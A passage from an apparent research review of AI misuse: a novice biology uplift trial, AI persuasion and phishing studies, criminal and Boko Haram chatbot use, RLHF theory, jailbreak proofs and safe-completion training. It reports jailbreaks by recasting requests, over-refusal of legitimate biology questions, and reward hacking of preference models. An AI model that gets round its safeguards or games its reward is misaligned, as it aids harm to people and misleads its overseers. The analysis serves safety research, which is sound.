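A written plan leaves out the manual work, which beginners often get wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

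The team assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

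The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

There was no statistically significant difference on the main measure. Participants with models did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average, but the difference in success rates was significant only among those who attended regularly. Excluding everyone else weakens the comparison a little, because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other.

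#### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the models made no difference. Four successes against five would not be at all surprising then, but they may also be unsurprising if the models helped, especially when so few people succeed.

If the models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about one time in four. A trial with the same low success rate would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

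The team had expected many more people to succeed, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, which would have been a risk ratio of about 2.1. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out the relative improvement it was designed to find, or the possibility that the models made people much less successful.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, including pipette use and a final measurement. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate with language models would be 43%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 22% to 79%. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability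 that the effect is positive.

This estimate is more informative than the count of four against five because it uses far more successes. But the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern. The estimate is consistent with other evidence from the trial. When the team divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The most reasonable conclusion is that the models probably helped novices somewhat and that an enormous effect is unlikely.

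#### Why the models didn't help more

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the second core task. Participants who used the models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to copy from video than from text.

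Participants were also poor judges of how much models help. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. This is a reason to be cautious about testers' impressions of how useful a model would be to someone else.

The trial left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. The team provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. Models might be more or less useful for those steps than for the ones tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders and was consulted on aspects of the design. The team registered its main measure in advance and assessed samples blind, which left little room for the Forum's involvement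 to influence the result.

A more important limitation is the age of the models. Most of the trial relied on models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before it ended. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

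In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, a much more worrying view than that of Mouton and colleagues. Their evidence is a set of examples, which can show that a model gives sound guidance but not that people succeed because of it. In the laboratory trial, guidance often did not lead beginners to succeed. The trial is weaker evidence about a determined person with some training, who could spot errors and keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

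### Persuasion and one-sided text

The harm from misleading text depends on how readers respond to it. Tests with the Pew questions showed that models trained with RLHF can express a narrow range of opinions, but didn't measure whether this changes anyone's mind. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,506 people, who each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. Afterwards, all the writers answered a survey about their own views, and another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts.

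The assistant influenced the posts, which is not very surprising, since accepting a suggestion is easier than writing a sentence. It also somewhat shifted the opinions writers gave in the survey, though they had asked only for help with writing. Reading the suggestions may have persuaded them, or they may have talked themselves into a view by arguing for it.

The experiment covered only one topic. Participants took the survey right after writing, so the change may not have lasted. The team also made the assistant one-sided on purpose, and a slant that arises by accident during training might be weaker or appear only on some subjects. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a company could do with a writing assistant than of what ordinary chatbots do to their users.

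In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British company, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

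The AI was also considerably better than the canvassers at getting people to give money to charity, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire because donors give up money. People who had talked to the AI gave it higher ratings on all seven persuasive techniques the team asked about, including giving concrete information about what a donation achieves. These ratings are weaker evidence of how the AI succeeded, because people who have just been persuaded may think better of everything their partner said.

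The comparison may favor the AI, because canvassers usually talk to people aloud. A typed conversation removes their voice and manner, and it suits a system that can write a paragraph of facts in seconds. But scammers and propagandists also often work in writing, so the setting is realistic for online misuse. A propagandist would still have to get people into a conversation first.

In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, but it hadn't tested how readers reacted. The 2026 results make that judgement plausible for newer models. They don't show that the AI would be as persuasive when arguing for something false, because asking for a donation to a real charity requires no deception, and readers of a false claim may know or discover the facts.

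### Which kinds of output have given measurable help

The evidence of an effect on people is strongest for persuasion. The AI did better than skilled professionals, by a margin too large and too precisely measured to be chance. But much of the text in these experiments was harmless in itself. An argument about social media or an appeal for a charity becomes harmful only when someone uses it to mislead people, and none of these trials measured that harm.

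How much a model helps with fraud depends on what the scammer would otherwise do. Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written emails did much better than ordinary spam, had no clear advantage in clicks over an expert's emails, and took far less time than tailoring messages by hand. The measured benefit is therefore mostly saved time. This can still matter a lot, even though a trial that counted only clicks per email would miss it. A criminal who can send 12 times as many good emails will probably find more victims, even if each email works no better than before.

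Within an hour, chatbots gave an MIT class a plausible outline of how to cause a pandemic, but the biology trials on planning, question-answering and laboratory work found no significant improvement from using AI models on their main measures. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate does suggest a modest benefit for novices using mid-2025 models.

Part of this contrast comes from what people do with the text. A scammer can send a phishing email or a persuasive message as written, without understanding why it works. Someone following laboratory instructions still has to choose materials, handle them correctly and recognise mistakes. Harmful output should therefore help more reliably with fraud and persuasion than with biology.

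The contrast also arises partly because help with phishing is easier to measure than help with laboratory work. More than half of the recipients clicked on a good phishing email, while only nine of 153 novices completed the core laboratory tasks, and small trials reveal little when success is that rare. The trials give good reason to doubt that early models turned beginners into capable virologists. They are much weaker evidence that those models gave no help, and weaker still that later models give none.

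## Records of criminal and violent use

Records of crimes concern people who meant to do harm, unlike the volunteers and investigators who took part in the trials and audits. The first reports of criminals using ChatGPT appeared within weeks of its release.

### Early observations and predictions

*OPWNAI*, a January 2023 report by the security company Check Point Research, describes three threads that criminals posted on underground hacking forums in late December 2022.

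In one thread, a forum member shared a basic file-stealing program he had made with ChatGPT. Check Point confirmed that it was what he claimed. In another, a man known for selling stolen databases posted what he called his first program, which encrypted files. Someone who fixed its errors could have turned it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The third thread contained instructions for building an illegal online marketplace with ChatGPT, though its code only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

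These are real observations of criminals trying ChatGPT, but none includes a victim. Check Point also claims the cases showed that many such criminals had no programming skills, but only the second case clearly fits. The first man had shared malicious software before and was showing less skilled members what they could do. Check Point predicted that more sophisticated criminals would follow, but thought it was too early to say whether ChatGPT would become a favourite criminal tool.

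Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *ChatGPT* (2023) that March, after experts from across the agency tried out criminal uses in workshops. They found uses for GPT-3.5 in fraud, terrorism, propaganda and cybercrime, all of which still worked when they checked GPT-4. This is compatible with the improvement over GPT-3.5 that OpenAI reported, because OpenAI measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, whereas Europol's experts only had to find a way to make it comply.

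Europol was especially worried about phishing. Bad grammar had given away many scam emails, and ChatGPT could now correct it for criminals who knew little English. Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provided was freely available on the internet, but argued that its specific steps and answers to follow-up questions made crimes much easier to understand and commit. The workshops had no comparison group to test this claim about uplift.

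Europol also states that criminals quickly used ChatGPT to create malicious software. Its example is a December 2022 demonstration by Check Point researchers, which shows only that ChatGPT could be used this way. Check Point's forum cases would have been better evidence. Europol gave police a longer version of its report, which may contain more evidence.

### A romance scam from start to finish

OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has banned since 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven operations, including "Date Bait", OpenAI's name for a romance scam that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and also connected their own software to OpenAI's models.

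| Stage | What AI did | What people and other tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Making contact | Wrote advertisements for a fake dating service and posed as its flirtatious receptionist | Paid for social media advertising aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining |
| Winning trust | Wrote and translated romantic messages, and announced prizes for fictitious clients | Moved targets to the messaging app Telegram, ran fake dating sites and handed each target to a "mentor" |
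| Taking money | Wrote messages pressing the target to pay | Set paid "tasks", collected the transfers, invented final fees and then blocked the victim |

Each task cost the victim more than the last. A victim might pay for a VIP card, then pay a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it is about $1,200.

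The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run their business. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed accounts and wrote daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to get from each victim. One person, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked it for tax advice.

Many of these requests would be harmless from anyone else. A model that refused every request for a fraudulent message could still translate for the supervisors or help repair the website. To stop this kind of help, a developer has to work out what an account is for. A test that asks for one scam email at a time doesn't measure whether the developer can do this.

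A second Cambodian operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the money, then demanded fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, though it also produced a fake membership card for a bar association. A public FBI warning about this scam is independent evidence that it existed. OpenAI's evidence of how the scammers used ChatGPT comes mainly from the scammers' activity on the service.

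OpenAI estimates that Date Bait probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and workers may exaggerate their results to please their supervisors.

The records contain little evidence of how much difference the AI-written text made. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was an important reason people responded to Date Bait. Its evidence on propaganda is clearer. A user linked to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Audience size explains this gap much better than writing quality does, although six tweets aren't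 enough to tell whether a human writer would have done better.

### Violent attacks

On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself and set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion, asking about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but questions of this kind are easy to research with a search engine. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but the police account does not show that he needed it.

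In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The German broadcaster DW reports that he had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A manifesto can spread an attacker's ideas and perhaps inspire others, but it doesn't help anyone carry out a stabbing, and attackers wrote manifestos long before chatbots existed.

Developers sometimes find worrying conversations that aren't linked to any known attack. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. Experts who examined some of the conversations considered the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. This is evidence that ChatGPT gave users accurate information, but it doesn't establish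 why they asked or whether they could have acted on the answers.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that Broekaert and Webber found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. Terrorists may have found the tools more useful, but the rise could also have come from the general growth in chatbot use or from police checking suspects' chat histories more often.

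### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews covered both of Boko Haram's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State.

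The former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify and repair captured weapons, design explosives, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists had come to the camps to train selected commanders and had supplied laptops. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that each AI team had five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions to a commander or the team.

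Chatbots refused some of the requests, but trained users said they could get around the restrictions. Many of the questions would not have looked dangerous anyway. For example, ISWAP, the faction aligned with Islamic State, asked how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. If his account is right, the chatbot helped by applying well-known advice about small, well-coordinated units to the group's own problem.

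Similar accounts from rival factions are hard to dismiss as one man's boasting. They are good evidence that Boko Haram organised its use of AI and that safeguards didn't reliably stop it, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped. Former members said AI had made their bombs more powerful. However, AI skills reached the group through the same networks that carry knowledge of weapons and drones, so a fighter might credit a chatbot with something a foreign trainer taught him. People can also misjudge how much a chatbot helps them, as the participants in the laboratory trial did.

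HSToday reports that Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder claim that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks. The interviews support the more cautious account. To establish the bolder claim, a researcher would need to know what the factions could have done without AI over the same period.

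Reports also disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Most of the use they described took place in 2024, according to ASIS International, so the later dates would mean that some people were recalling events from a year or two earlier. AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. That may be true, but in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, cited in the same article, models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The answers to the other prompts would not necessarily have been useful to a terrorist.

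*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, is more restrained. It warns that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on worst-case speculation, and it expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings on this group are based on reported use rather than speculation. They are consistent with CSIS's expectation of cumulative effects, because the uses she found were mostly improvements to conventional attacks.

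### What the records miss

A developer can see what happens only on its own platform. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI would have had far less reason to suspect that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had not returned.

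The same user described teams that ran Chinese models on their own computers. Developers generally can't see how people use models run this way, so their misuse is less likely to appear in any developer's records. Boko Haram members also used several companies' products, and each company could have seen only part of the activity.

Detected cases may also be unusual. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he is a scammer is easier to catch than someone who asks only for translations. Careful criminals may never appear in a threat report, and the most successful criminals are probably more careful than average. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and have a reason to prefer those in which they stopped someone.

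These gaps can distort the recorded mix of harms. Suppose that 1,000 scammers and 10 people planning attacks use a chatbot. If the developer detects 5% of the scammers and half of the attackers, it will record 50 scammers and five attackers, making attackers look ten times as common relative to scammers as they are. The error could just as easily go the other way, because a scam involves months of messages, while a lone attacker may ask only a few questions.

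Even a complete record would not show that chatbots caused the harm. If 40% of adults use chatbots, we would expect about 40% of attackers to have used one even if it helped none of them. Investigators could learn more by checking whether an attacker followed the chatbot's advice, had tried and failed without it, or had already found the same information elsewhere. They can rarely establish this from a chat history alone.

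### The recorded harms and the early tests

Anthropic's crowd workers most often tried to elicit discrimination and hate speech, and about half of the tasks at DEF CON concerned false or inconsistent statements. By contrast, the seven cases in OpenAI's 2026 report are two scams, four covert propaganda campaigns and what looks like an attempt by a foreign intelligence service to recruit Americans.

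GPT-4's expert testers came closest to anticipating this, since they found the model better at writing messages than at listing targets. Date Bait similarly used advertising to find victims and AI to help talk to them. The testers paid less attention to whether propaganda would find an audience. In the campaign against Takaichi, which apparently used other companies' models, the YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each.

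None of the seven cases involved writing malicious software, although Check Point and Europol had warned about it. This is weak evidence that such use is rare, because OpenAI selected the cases and criminals can write code with other models.

In testing for violent uses, developers have concentrated on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, while the attacks and plans described here involved knives, guns, conventional explosives and drones. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies pay too little attention to terrorists' use of their products, and Juelich's interviews support this criticism. But the focus on weapons of mass destruction can be reasonable, since a single successful attack could kill far more people than all the recorded cases together. Some of the former Boko Haram members were open to using such weapons, though the group's use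 of AI remains conventional.

Insults and discrimination hardly appear in these records, but the records are a very poor guide to how common they are. Threat reports cover people who deliberately misuse a model, and a job applicant rejected because of a chatbot's biased answer will probably never find out.

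## Why training leaves harmful knowledge within reach

The Cambodian scammers and Boko Haram's fighters got help from models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. This is possible because RLHF changes which answers a model tends to give and isn't meant to erase what it has learned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Knowledge of money laundering is similar because a bank's fraud team needs it as much as a criminal does.

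### The RLHF objective

During RLHF, the software adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

The reward is the preference model's score for an answer. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that RLHF starts from. The divergence measures how far training has moved the model from that starting point. It is the average of ln (new probability / reference probability) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

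Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The preference model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a model trained without the penalty might give the same few high-scoring answers every time.

If training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer to a request would become

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the total of reference probability × e^(reward/β) over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, an answer that the reference model might give never reaches a probability of exactly zero, however badly it scores.

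Suppose that β is 1 and that the reference model responds to a certain request with either a harmful answer (probability 0.2) or a refusal (0.8). If the preference model scores the refusal 6 points higher, the harmful answer's new probability is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × e⁶) ≈ 0.0006.

If the preference model partly misses the harm, perhaps because the request is in an unusual form, and scores the refusal only 0.5 points higher, the same calculation gives about 0.13, not much below the original 0.2. The table also gives results for a smaller β and for two worse scoring errors.

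| Refusal's lead in reward | Harmful answer, β = 1 | Harmful answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0006 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 (harmful answer scores higher) | 0.29 | 0.97 |

A probability of 0.0006 is about one in 1,600, so a chatbot that received this request a million times would give the harmful answer about 600 times. A developer could make that number negligible by lowering β, but this would also magnify the preference model's mistakes. In the last row, the lower β makes the chatbot nearly always give the harmful answer because of a fairly small mistake. The preference model's mistakes on some requests are therefore a larger danger than the probabilities staying above zero.

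### What the formula leaves out

Training changes parameters that affect the model's responses to all requests, but it uses only a sample of the requests people will make. How the model responds to the others depends on how well it generalises. The formula leaves this out by treating every request separately, as if training could set the probability of each answer to each request.

Real training also only approximates the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. The effect of β is also less clear than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Developers can also replace the reference model with the partly trained one and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement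 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k rounds of this should be equivalent to dividing β by k. In its experiments, however, the resets led to much better answers, by a measure of true quality, than a lower β did. The worked example therefore indicates the direction of the effects but not their size.

The formula also takes the reward as given, although a model can learn to produce outputs that score well only on one particular preference model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one to train a chat model. The two preference models gave the chat model similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores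 than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was not real. Larger preference models were less prone to this error.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues offered an early explanation of why preference models misjudge requests. They had some workers ask for ordinary help and choose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a full answer to a dangerous question is helpful, and a refusal to answer an innocent one is harmless. If someone rewords a harmful request as an ordinary one, the preference for helpfulness may outweigh the preference for harmlessness.

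The training data may have made this worse. Workers trying to provoke harmful answers always continued from the more harmful one, so their conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues say this method explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching the model to behave well.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness using the dataset that Bai and colleagues released. They trained 54 small preference models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The harmlessness models preferred a refusal for 99% of XSTest's unsafe questions, but preferred an answer for only 6% of its safe ones.

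Models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained only on the relevant one. The mixed models got 86% of the simple XSTest refusals that at least one specialised model had got right, but only 33% on the same measure for questions from Do-Not-Answer. This measure is demanding because it credits the specialised models with everything that either one got right, including lucky guesses.

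Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero. In the worked example, cutting the refusal's lead from 6 to 3 would make the harmful answer about 20 times as likely. A developer could compensate with a lower β, but that would also magnify any mistakes.

The conflict may be milder in commercial systems, which are far larger. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models improved on both goals at once and depended less on the exact mix of training data. But larger models have not solved the problem, since several leading models in 2026 still refused many legitimate biology questions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to compressing many human judgements into one number, which can make a model worse on one goal as it improves on another.

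### Requests that safety training didn't cover

*Jailbroken* (2023) argues that safety training covers fewer situations than pretraining does, so a model can be capable in situations where it has not learned to refuse. In the worked example, such a situation would be a request where the refusal's lead has shrunk from 6 to 0.5 or less.

Poor coverage in training fits ChatGPT's results: it refused 98 of 100 direct requests, then answered 95 of those 98 once researchers had recast them. A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce the same result, and the test can't show which explanation is right. Poor coverage better explains GPT-4's worse behaviour in Farsi, because changing the language doesn't make a harmful answer any more helpful. It may also explain why RLHF had so little effect on covert dialect prejudice, which contractors can hardly detect in a single answer.

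Training may also be superficial even for the requests it covers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the opening words of an answer.

### A proof with strong assumptions

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prove that making bad behaviour rare can never make a model safe from every prompt. They score sentences from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and describe the model as a mixture:

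model = α × ill-behaved component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component.

One can think of the components as models of different parts of the training text, such as abusive forums and polite correspondence. The ill-behaved component's share before the user types anything is α.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, α must be greater than zero. Second, the ill-behaved component's average score must be below some negative number γ for every prompt. Third, the components must remain distinguishable, so each further sentence from the ill-behaved component must provide, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, d, that it came from that component. This evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's probability under the ill-behaved component to its probability under the other.

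A prompt changes the components' shares, much as a new page changes a reader's guess about which of two authors wrote a book. Under these assumptions, some prompt always exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Its length in sentences is

(ln (1/α) + ln (1/ε) + ln 4) / d.

If α is one in a billion, d is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 2.4 sentences are enough. Training that made the ill-behaved component another billion times rarer would add only about two sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

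The proof also covers a model that writes n answers and shows only the best one. This adds ln n / d to the required length. With 16 answers, as in Anthropic's rejection sampling, that is about a quarter of a sentence. In a conversation, the model's refusals increase the amount of text the attacker needs.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a chat version of Llama 2. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from it, so they trained a second copy to behave badly as a substitute. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, roughly as predicted. However, the tests covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not instructions for crimes. A copy trained to write only one kind of statement is also probably easier to distinguish than anything inside a real model. With d at 10, a typical sentence would be about 22,000 times as likely under one component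 as under the other.

It is unclear whether real models meet the assumptions. A small α is easy to accept, since a language model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text. But the ill-behaved component must also stay bad after every prompt, and a model might learn to become more cautious as a conversation gets worse. The proof also covers only how a model behaves, not whether its answers are correct. A model with no knowledge of explosives could be pushed into attempting an answer and still give useless instructions.

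The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt any guarantee based only on making bad answers rare, but it doesn't show that attacks must stay easy. Wolf and colleagues note that attacking a better-trained model takes a longer prompt. They also conjecture, from preliminary evidence, that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

### How far better training can go

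Safety training does reduce harm. In the worked example, a lead of 6 makes the harmful answer more than 300 times less likely. Bai and colleagues found that models trained to be both helpful and harmless were much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful, and were still very helpful.

If the preference model's mistakes are the main problem, developers can find and correct them. Bai and colleagues retrained their preference and chat models roughly every week with new human feedback, which considerably improved the chat models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by having workers rank the two separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, then trained the chat model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on cost. Whenever the cost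 exceeded the limit, the training gave it more weight. After three rounds, people rated the chat model more helpful and less harmful than before.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost, a measure of harmfulness. An average can hide rare failures. If harmless answers cost −1 and harmful ones 10, a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time averages −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. A stricter limit would reduce that 5% but would not necessarily eliminate it.

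#### Reasoning about rules

Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for refusing, as OpenAI did for its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI gave a model requests together with the relevant written policy and recorded its reasoning and answers. It then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model to produce the same reasoning without it. This could reduce the problem of coverage, because a rule can cover wordings missing from the training data.

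A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still answer one that is worded less suspiciously. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It refused the one that sounded more suspicious but fully answered the other. The researchers blame training that focuses on the user's apparent intention. An attacker can hide their intention, and the details in an answer are equally dangerous whatever the reason for the request.

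#### Safe completions

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to make its answers safe instead of mainly deciding which requests to refuse. For a request with both legitimate and harmful uses, the model can give general information and leave out the details that would help someone do harm. Yuan and colleagues call these answers safe completions. One model scores how safe an answer is and another how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and

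reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the general answer wins. Adding them would instead give the dangerous answer 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so helpfulness could nearly make up for the danger. Multiplication prevents this only if the safety score is right. If the dangerous answer were wrongly scored 1 for safety, it would get the highest reward.

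To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests on illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT use, judging safety for themselves without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
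| Matched pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence about the method. It suggests that helpfulness can increase greatly with no loss of safety, and so that developers don't always have to trade one for the other. In a larger test, in which an AI model judged responses to about 9,000 requests, safety improved mostly on requests with an unclear purpose. On openly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall but declined slightly on those about illicit behaviour.

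Failures also became less serious. On requests related to biological weapons, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results have the usual weakness of a developer's own tests, and the requests came from everyday use rather than from attackers who kept changing their approach. In spring 2026, after OpenAI had introduced safe completions, Government Accountability Office investigators who kept varying their approach still got information from ChatGPT that could help with an attack.

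The method also deliberately allows some risk. OpenAI's earlier policy was to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, but the new one permits answers such as a broad overview of how car thieves work. The model should still refuse if the user states a harmful aim. A patient user might combine several general answers into something more useful, and tests of single requests can't measure this.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction. It calls refusal-centred safety potentially "shallow and brittle", but aims to keep refusals and add explanations and constructive alternatives.

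### Removing the knowledge

Better preference data, reasoning about rules and safe completions all change a model's responses rather than its underlying knowledge. A developer can change that knowledge by removing text from the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Software checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder one used a small language model to keep harmless documents in the last stage of pretraining. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

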